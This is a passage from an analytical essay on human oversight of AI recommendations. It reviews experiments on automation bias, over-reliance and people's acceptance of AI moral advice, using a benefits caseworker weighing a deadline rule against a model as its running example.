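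Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that exceptions raised it noticeably, which suggests that managers were not trading length of service for better work. Managers who made many exceptions seem to have been biased towards certain applicants or mistaken about what their interviews revealed. The data cannot separate these causes, or show whether the managers would have ignored a colleague's ratings just as often. Some overrides may have been justified by a fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg, even though overrides were harmful on average.

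These managers usually did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that interviews could be more informative for skilled jobs with complex tasks. The caseworker may also learn more from telephoning a claimant than these managers learned from an interview.

### Following advice that fits an existing belief

People discount some advice more than other advice. Researchers in public administration have tested for selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice more often when it matches a stereotype. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The first experiment found no automation bias, meaning that participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

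The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction, algorithm or expert, again made no significant difference. Participants' existing beliefs about the group affected their use of the advice more clearly than its source did.

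A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. Staff will not necessarily follow advice selectively, but an office cannot assume that an impartial model will lead to impartial decisions, because staff may accept its warnings about one group and dismiss the same warnings about another.

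### Her first view when the rule and model conflict

An overseer who disagrees with her only advisor has to override the advice to follow her own judgment. When a rule and a model give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one answer will always match hers, so she can follow her own judgment and still cite an authority for it. None of these experiments gave people two conflicting sources of this kind, but egocentric discounting and selective adherence both suggest that she will often judge whichever source matches her first view to be right.

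This is not necessarily irrational, because her agreement with a source is some evidence that it is right. How much evidence depends on her accuracy. Suppose that refusal is the right answer for 60% of late claims, that the model is right 80% of the time and the caseworker 70%, whichever answer is correct, and that their errors are unrelated. The model recommends a grant, but she initially thinks the office should refuse. The odds that a grant is right are then

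(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.14

which is a probability of about 53%. The table shows how this changes with her first view and with her opinion of her own accuracy.

| Her first view | How often she thinks she is right | Probability she should give to a grant being right |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 70% | 86% |
| Refuse | 70% | 53% |
| Refuse | 85% | 32% |

If she judges her own accuracy correctly, she should follow the model in either case, though it is only slightly the better choice when she first favours refusal. If she thinks she is right 85% of the time, she will refuse the claim and cite the deadline. She switches once she puts her accuracy above about 73%, so even slight overconfidence can lead her to side with the rule, even if she has no special respect for rules or distrust of models.

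The office's records could easily mislead readers about which source its staff prefer. Suppose two caseworkers each decide 100 claims where the model recommends a grant but the rule requires refusal, and each keeps to their first view 90% of the time. One initially favours a grant in 60 cases and grants 58, while the other initially favours a grant in 20 and grants 26. The first seems to lean towards the model and the second strongly towards the rule, although neither prefers either source. The office could discover this only if both had written down their first view before seeing the model's recommendation.

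## Whether people notice when the model is wrong

Offices keep a human overseer partly to catch the model's mistakes, but how often she agrees with the model does not show whether she would catch them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's in 79% of those. This need not mean they deferred blindly, because they were right in 96% of the cases where they accepted it and in only 32% of those where they refused.

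Over-reliance is visible only when the advice is wrong, and even then one shared mistake is weak evidence of it. An overseer who always follows a model that is right 95% of the time will repeat its errors in the other 5%, but she may still do better than she would alone. It is stronger evidence of over-reliance if she had information that counted against the advice and did not use it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias, commission errors (acting on a wrong output) and omission errors (missing what the machine did not flag). The caseworker makes a commission error if the contractor's model recommends paying a claim the office has already paid and she pays it without checking the payment records. She makes an omission error if the office also relies on the model to flag forged letters and she does not examine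 a forged letter because the model did not flag it.

### False alarms and missed problems

An AI tool's mistakes can lead mammogram readers to miss cancers without leading them to raise more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which ten professional readers examined 60 cases, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. Among the cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms it wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they worked without it.

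Readers can examine and reject a mark on the screen, but nothing prompts them to look again at an unmarked area. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated less often and more briefly on cases where the tool had missed a cancer. These differences were only about 6% and 4%, which seems too small to explain such a large loss. Readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that these readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

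Experience may help more with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without an AI's markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the markings. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way, although each group supplied only 30 readings.

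The caseworker sees every late claim, so when the model is wrong, she mainly risks commission errors. If an office let the model approve routine claims and sent her only the suspicious ones, that arrangement would create omission errors she could not catch.

### Five conversations with an advisor

People might still learn which advisors to distrust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues (November 2026), reports four experiments on whether they do. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that people in the first two experiments got about half right, no better than guessing.

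Each participant then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, usually a language model, and answered them again. The researchers chose which answer the advisor would argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, so the share of participants who switched answers measures its influence after the first four. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

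| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Switched: advisor always right so far | Switched: right half the time | Switched: never right so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | An answer they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | An answer they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Their surest correct answer | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
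| 3 (97 people) | Their surest correct answer | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

People relied much more on the advisor with the good record when they received feedback, but did not distinguish between the advisors without it. In the last row, the advisor that had always been wrong seems to have had more influence, but the difference was not significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 points in favour of the good advisor to 30 points in favour of the bad one.

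In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers picked a fifth question that the participant was unsure about, and the advisor was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, they picked the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Every advisor argued against that answer, including the "reliable" one, which had been right four times before. All four percentages for Experiment 3 are therefore shares of people who gave up a correct answer.

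Feedback protected people from the advisor with a bad record, but it also made them more likely to follow the other advisor's first mistake. Of those who had seen that advisor be right four times, 67% followed its wrong advice, compared with 38% of those who had talked to the same advisor without learning the answers. Jones and colleagues did not test this difference, but a rough calculation suggests that chance would seldom produce one so large. Feedback showed participants how accurate the advisor had been, which is useful on average but does not show whether its current advice is right.

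People also relied heavily on the model in the first conversation. Good advice increased their reliance only a little, and feedback about errors reduced it, much as we would expect from the 2015 forecasting experiments.

#### Resisting a claim without doubting its source

Participants were somewhat able to tell false claims from correct ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, which concerned questions they felt sure about, participants without feedback who disagreed with the advisor gave in to 81% of its correct arguments and 48% of its false ones. Yet people who had just resisted several false arguments were no warier of the advisor in the fifth conversation. In Experiment 2, participants relied on all three advisors equally, although they said afterwards that the always-right one had made fewer mistakes than the others.

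A caseworker could reject several bad recommendations, one at a time, without ever concluding that the model is bad. A running count of the recommendations she later found to be wrong might help her notice that it is.

When people were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. Those who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability did somewhat better on the original questions but resisted the advisor no more than others did. People who enjoy effortful thinking, however, were harder to persuade.

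#### Language models compared with human advisors

In Experiment 4, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, the 263 people receiving advice ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was the model and 65% when it was human. These figures include conversations in which they had agreed with the advisor from the start. Having a record of four correct answers rather than two raised the model's success on the fifth question from 55% to 90%, but made no significant difference for human advisors (45% and 51%).

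The researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI, so this is not the label effect that Logg and colleagues measured. Nearly everyone who talked to the language model recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they had an AI. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' messages, and the humans had no special knowledge of the questions. Even when arguing for the correct answer, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. The result shows that a language model argues more convincingly than a stranger, but not necessarily that people prefer machines.

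Conversation itself can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Experiment 3 comes close to such a test. Half of its 420 participants received only a one-line message stating which answer was supposedly correct, and 17% of them gave up the correct answer they were most sure of. Among those who had a conversation, 42% did.

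### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The students in the first three experiments were answering puzzles for course credit, but professionals with training and a reputation to protect also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and asked them to rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast-imaging findings. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

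| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The table compares readings with right and wrong suggestions but includes no unaided readings, so part of each gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. The suggestions came from a simulated product with a 30% error rate, so the figures do not predict how often a real system would mislead radiologists. The opening run of correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists less watchful, as the reliable advisor's record did for participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

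RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists safeguards that Dratsch proposed, including showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. A randomised trial from summer 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is relevant to the second safeguard. The 44 participating physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

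The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. Nobody had to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. The training did not make physicians immune to flawed advice, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

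Planted errors could be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, therefore left GPT-4's mistakes as they were. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases without help or with one of three kinds of advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, the share of radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis depended on the format:

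- 25% to 31% after a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- 30% after step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis;
- 63% to 80% after a list of five possible diagnoses with the wrong one at the top.

Some radiologists may have reached the wrong diagnosis on their own, so these results don't measure deference alone. The result for the list is still surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one explanation too early. Seeing five diagnoses with short justifications may have made the radiologists think someone had already considered the alternatives.

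Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those who worked unaided, and the advantage over the other formats remained after controlling for whether the advice was right. But they repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw only an answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it produced the reasoning (80% against 75%). In the cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. The benefit may come more from better advice, and from more willingness to accept good advice, than from error detection.

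### When outcomes seem to confirm a wrong model

Feedback helped the students because they could see from it directly that the advisor had been wrong. Outcomes at work are rarely so clear. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians each saw a series of 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

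The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

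Their own choices made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, the expected number of recoveries among the 30 patients in each group is

highly sensitive: 30 × (0.893 × 0.7 + 0.107 × 0.2) ≈ 19

less sensitive: 30 × (0.557 × 0.7 + 0.443 × 0.2) ≈ 14

A physician who looked only at how many patients got better would conclude that the AI had sorted them well. To find the mistake, she would have to compare the treated patients in the two groups. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it, yet the physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

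Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels at first was reasonable, because the disease was unfamiliar and the physicians had no other information. But they did not revise that view over 60 patients. The caseworker's choices can similarly hide a model's mistakes. If she investigates only the claims that the model marks as doubtful, most of the fraud the office finds will be among them, even if fraud is just as common among the other claims.

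### Call screeners who had more than a score

The best evidence that overseers can catch errors comes from a fault in a real system. Call screeners at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 using administrative records. If the model scored the risk of a child later being removed from home at 18 or higher, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

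Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

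Screeners did better when the score was too low. Among reports that showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported these decisions, as more than half of the underestimated families they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Screeners treated reports that should have carried the mandatory label about the same, however low the displayed score was.

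The screeners had paid at least some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose more of the high-risk ones. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They showed much less sign of noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The mammography readers did the reverse, dismissing false alarms but missing cancers the tool had not marked. One likely reason is that a screener has to consider every call, so she learns what the caller reported even when the score is low. Screeners may also be cautious, since investigating a family unnecessarily may seem less serious than leaving a child in danger.

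Even the corrected score can be wrong about a family, and many errors were small, so a screener who investigated a report with a mistaken label may have had good reasons. But although the mandatory label meant that a written policy backed the model's score, screeners still followed their own judgment about a third of the time.

### Which differences explain who caught the error

| Who received wrong output | Did they learn the outcome? | What else they could use | Experience | Result |
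|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with feedback, Experiment 3 | Yes, clearly | Their own reasoning | Little | 21% followed a bad advisor, 67% a good one |
| Students without feedback, Experiment 3 | No | Their own reasoning | Little | 48% and 38% did |
| Mammography radiologists | None reported | The same image | Low to high | 20% to 46% of ratings correct |
| Physicians with flawed ChatGPT advice | None reported | The case and references | Qualified, trained in AI | Scored 14 points lower |
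| Physicians with false patient labels | Yes, but hard to interpret | Nothing | Over 10 years on average | Mostly kept to the labels |
| Call screeners | None reported | The call and full records | Had screened without the tool | Caught many low scores, fewer high ones |

Experience alone does not explain the pattern, because the mammography readers and the physicians were highly experienced. In the radiology experiments, experience reduced errors but did not reliably prevent them. Feedback explains the difference between Jones and colleagues' two groups of students, but it did not help the physicians with false labels.

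An explanation that fits the results better is that the screeners had independent information and the radiologists did not. The screeners heard the call, which the model had not used, and could read the correct family history in the county's records when the score had treated it as zero. The radiologists had only the image that the supposed AI had also examined. People also have to use such information, though. The physicians in Pakistan could consult other references and still did worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and wonder whether newer staff would do as well. They could not test either explanation, since nobody had randomly assigned screeners to different conditions.

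In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports that contained the right figures. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each one they rejected. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. An office that makes a caseworker justify every override, but not every agreement, should therefore expect her to miss more of the model's mistakes. Strong contrary evidence can outweigh the extra effort, since the screeners often overrode the mandatory label even though doing so took an extra step.

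### Disputes in which no correct answer arrives

A biopsy can eventually show whether a radiologist was right, but no comparable test can settle whether the office should forgive a deadline missed through grief. A tribunal may rule on the claim, but its ruling shows what that tribunal thinks the law requires, and two panels may disagree. There may be no later evidence on the moral question.

The students without feedback are the closest match to an overseer in this position, and they relied on an advisor with four wrong answers as much as on one with four right answers. People are also easier to mislead when they are unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate from their pooled experiments that people who were right but only halfway up the confidence scale would give in to a language model's false argument 82% of the time, compared with 60% for those at 90% confidence. People in the middle of the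 scale moved towards true and false answers about equally readily. If moral disputes work the same way, a fluent model will influence the caseworker most when the caseworker is least able to judge its argument, whether the argument is good or bad. This extrapolates from puzzles with known answers, and people may resist machines more on moral questions.

She can still check the facts behind such a decision. The hospital can confirm the dates of the claimant's stay, and the payment records can show whether the office has already paid him. She can catch an error about either without waiting for an outcome, provided she looks before she reads the model's reasons. The office could also add test claims with an undisputed factual flaw, such as a duplicate payment, to find out how often staff notice. It could ask a second caseworker to decide some of the disputed claims without seeing the recommendation,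 which would show how much the model changes decisions but not which decision is right.

Mistakes in applying the written rule are easier to notice than the model's mistakes, whether or not the rule is fair. Anyone with a calendar can immediately see whether a colleague has miscounted the nine days, but no similarly simple check shows whether the model has given too much weight to a sympathetic letter. However, establishing whether the deadline itself gives the wrong result for this claimant is as hard as establishing whether the model does.

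## Whether distrust of machines on moral questions changes what people decide

Most experiments on moral advice have found that it influences people about as much when they think it comes from an AI as when they think it comes from a human. Many people think that a machine should not make moral decisions, but someone can hold that view and still be open to a machine's advice. So even if the caseworker holds it, she may not discount the model's recommendation when a claim depends on whether grief excuses a missed deadline.

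### Who people think should decide

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) reported nine studies of life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. In most of them, participants read about a human or a computer that had to make such a decision. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that it was appropriate for that decision-maker to decide, that it should be the one to decide, and that it should be forbidden from deciding (reverse scored). The average of the three ratings measures how acceptable participants found the decision-maker. Each study in the table had about 240 participants.

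| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap in standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices on the road | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The aversion persisted when the outcome was good. Participants found a computer whose decision cured the child about as acceptable as a doctor whose decision led to his death (2.71 against 2.81), although these ratings come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions. Another study compared a failed drone strike with a successful one. Success made both the officer and the computer more acceptable, but did not significantly change the gap between them. However, participants may still have expected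 the computer to do worse in other cases, because one good result is weak evidence that a machine is reliable in general.

Bigman and Gray argue that people object to machines making moral decisions partly because they believe machines can't fully think or feel. Participants in the parole study rated the computer's ability to think at 2.73 out of 5 and its ability to feel at 1.20, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the human committee. These ratings statistically accounted for about 60% of the gap in acceptability, and in the two surgery studies no significant gap remained once the analysis included them. The perceived ability to think accounted for most of the explained gap in the parole study, while the perceived ability to feel accounted for most of it in the drone study.

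The evidence that these beliefs cause the objection is weaker. Disliking a decision may instead lead people to think less of the mind behind it, and participants did credit the officer and the computer with more mind when the drone strike succeeded. Bigman and Gray also gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions. This raised its rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not significant. They suggest that an emotional machine may have unsettled people, cancelling any benefit.

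Limiting the machine to advice made a larger difference. When 100 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. The caseworker's office uses the arrangement that most of them preferred.

People were also more accepting of the computer when it had a better record, provided they could compare it directly with the doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer, but 72% did when its rate was 95%. Among people who rated only one decision-maker, the higher success rate had no significant effect. Bigman and Gray did not test non-moral decisions, so their results do not show that the objection is specific to morality.

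### Advice on trolley dilemmas

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether people resist a machine's moral advice. In December 2022, they repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it, and they kept three of each. Each participant read one of these six answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor", and then judged one of two trolley dilemmas. In one, the participant could save five people by pushing a stranger off a bridge, and in the other by switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one person.

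The table gives z-values, which are effects divided by their standard errors. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to arise by chance, but z measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

| Dilemma | Effect of the moral advisor's advice | Effect of ChatGPT's advice | Difference between the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger | z = 9.94 | z = 5.37 | z = −1.93 (p = .054) |
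| Switching the trolley | z = 3.74 | z = 3.76 | z = 0.49 (p = .622) |

Advice from either ChatGPT or the human advisor clearly influenced people. In an interview reported in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?* (Jørgensen, 2023), Ostermaier said that most participants in the bridge dilemma thought it wrong to push the stranger if ChatGPT had argued against it, and right if ChatGPT had argued for it. Krügel and colleagues describe the two sources' influence as almost the same. That fits the switch dilemma well, but the human advisor may have had somewhat more influence in the bridge dilemma.

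The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because it excluded anyone who could not later identify both the advisor and the advice. The team set this rule in advance, and it ensures that the remaining participants knew where their advice came from. But people who remember advice may be the ones it influenced most, so the effect on a typical reader could be smaller.

Participants also misjudged how much the advice had affected them. When Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. Participants received advice at random, so the judgments they would have made without it should have been similar on average across groups. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. A caseworker who says that a model did not influence her may likewise be mistaken.

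In the seminar talk *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (2023), Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel described three earlier experiments in which about 1,600 people faced a conflict between friendship and duty. An algorithm influenced them as much as an impartial human advisor did, whether its advice came from impartial people, participants did not know where it came from, or they even knew that it came from convicted criminals. The speakers concluded that a human in the loop is "a placebo rather than a panacea", because the AI mostly makes the decision. Their results support the weaker conclusion that people may simply be open to moral advice, whatever its source, since the human advisor had as much influence as the algorithm.

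### Advice on everyday dilemmas

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others, because few people will ever have to choose whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one conflict, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. British participants answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

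In Study 1, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice (p = .001), and the stated source did not significantly change this effect. Yet participants rated the philosopher more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They also rated him more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic. This matches Myers and Everett's finding that people trust human moral advisors more than AI ones.

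Study 1 is weak evidence that the two sources were *equally* persuasive. The estimated difference in their influence was about 2 points, but its 95% margin of error was about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. The gap in rated reliability was also small, so even if trust affects persuasion, the resulting difference in influence might have been too small to detect. The evidence for equal persuasiveness is stronger when combined with the trolley results and a dissertation by Wolff, who found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors in four studies of moral persuasion.

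Study 2 tested whether an advisor's record matters. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, then asked a language model called "AdviceAI" for help with problems of their own choosing. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the model to give useless advice. For example, it told one person with idle teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. Both groups then saw the same sensible recommendation from AdviceAI on the original dilemma and answered it again. The table shows the average change in their answers, calculated from the published statistical model.

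| AdviceAI's earlier advice | After an altruistic recommendation | After a selfish recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |
| Useless | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |

On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's early advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. Afterwards they said they were more willing to follow the useful version, but they did not follow it more. The confidence interval is consistent with a good record adding up to about 5 points to the recommendation's influence. One possible reason is that participants believed they were helping researchers improve AdviceAI, so they may have taken the sensible recommendation as a sign that it had improved.

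Study 3 varied the reasons given for the recommendation. All 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group read good reasons for it, such as what the seller could do with the extra $100. A second group read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might resent a low price.

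| Reasons given | Average change in answers |
|---|---|
| Good | About 10 points more selfish |
| None | 6.9 points more selfish |
| Absurd | 6.9 points more altruistic |

The first figure is an estimate from the published averages. Good reasons did not persuade people significantly more than no reasons, but by a rough calculation the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 7 points, so good reasons could have added nothing or doubled the recommendation's effect. The difference between no reasons and absurd ones was much clearer (partial η² = 0.09). Landes and colleagues advise caution about the finding that absurd reasons pushed people the other way, because they had not predicted it.

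*Justification optional* (2026), a larger trolley experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, supports the finding on good reasons. Its 1,269 participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether it supposedly came from a chatbot or a human. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma, which would explain why they accept it without reasons and why its source matters so little.

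### Deferring to an advisor and being convinced by reasons

Landes and colleagues distinguish two ways advice can change someone's mind. People defer when they treat the recommendation itself as a reason to believe what the advisor says. They are convinced when they weigh the advisor's reasons themselves and find them good. Most of us sensibly defer to physicists about the number of phases of matter because we cannot check. But if a friend points out that a heavy mountain bike would be slow on a flat, paved commute, we can see that for ourselves, even if the friend knows little about bikes. Deference and conviction can also combine, as when someone we already trust gives a good argument.

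Many philosophers are suspicious of deference on moral questions. Someone who believes only on a priest's word that eating meat is wrong may not understand why it would be wrong, or know what to think about a new case. Some writers on artificial moral advisors care more about results, and would accept deference to a machine that judged better than people do. That defence depends on people deferring more to better advisors, but in Study 2 AdviceAI influenced participants as much after useless advice as after useful advice.

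Landes and colleagues conclude from Study 3 that people defer to an AI's moral advice as long as the advice seems good enough. Another explanation is that the good reasons were already obvious. Anyone who reads that a laptop could sell for $300 instead of $200 knows the main argument for the higher price, so a recommendation without reasons may have prompted people to think of it. A stronger test would use reasons that participants were unlikely to think of on their own.

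Suppose a caseworker reviews a model's moral recommendations, and 10 of the next 100 overlook something her office would consider decisive. If she weighs every case herself, she notices 6 of the 10. If she weighs only half of the cases and accepts the rest because nothing looks absurd, she will notice about 3. Her name will still be on all 100 decisions, and anyone who reads the files will assume that she and the model reached the same judgments independently.

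She can tell whether the recommendation's reasons convinced her or she deferred to it by asking whether she would still grant the claim after learning that a software fault had produced the recommendation. The reasons would be as good as before, but if she had deferred, she would have lost her main ground for granting the claim.

A staff member who refuses a claim because it missed the deadline is also deferring. But the office wants her to defer to the deadline, because someone with authority has already weighed fairness to late claimants against the need for a fixed date. Nobody has yet done the same kind of weighing for the model's recommendations, so the office asks her to review them, and it won't get done if she defers to the model too.

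### Why stated distrust may not predict influence

Bigman and Gray studied whether people want machines to make moral decisions, while the experiments on advice tested whether a machine's recommendation changes what people decide, so the results do not contradict each other. Someone can believe that a computer should never decide on parole and still change her mind after reading its recommendation. To find out whether this objection affects how much a machine's advice influences people, researchers would need to ask participants who should decide a case and then give those same participants a machine's advice on it.

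The advice experiments also compare averages. They show that AI can receive lower ratings on average without having less influence on average, but someone who distrusts AI unusually strongly might still resist its advice more than others do. On general-knowledge questions, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* found that people who expressed more trust in a language model took its advice more often (r = .58). But they rated their trust afterwards, so following the advice may have increased it.

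Some of the distrust people express may concern the idea of a machine advisor more than the advice itself. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with the columnist's on dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

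### Graver decisions

People who accept an AI's advice about selling a laptop might reject it when lives are at stake. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied this in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) with 62 American military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human assistant in a command simulation for three months. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million). After making a first choice, they read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths.

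After the recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49%) changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). These rates are almost identical, but with so few cadets the true difference could be around 25 percentage points in either direction. All the cadets received advice, so some may have changed their answer simply because the researchers asked again.

The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 ended up where they had started. They evidently did not hold their second choice firmly. If the latest advice has the most influence, the order in which the caseworker reads things could matter. She knows the deadline before she opens a file, so she usually sees the model's recommendation last. Reminding her of the deadline and its purpose after she reads the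 recommendation might restore some of the rule's influence. Nobody has tested this, and the cadets' situation was different because both recommendations came from the same assistant.

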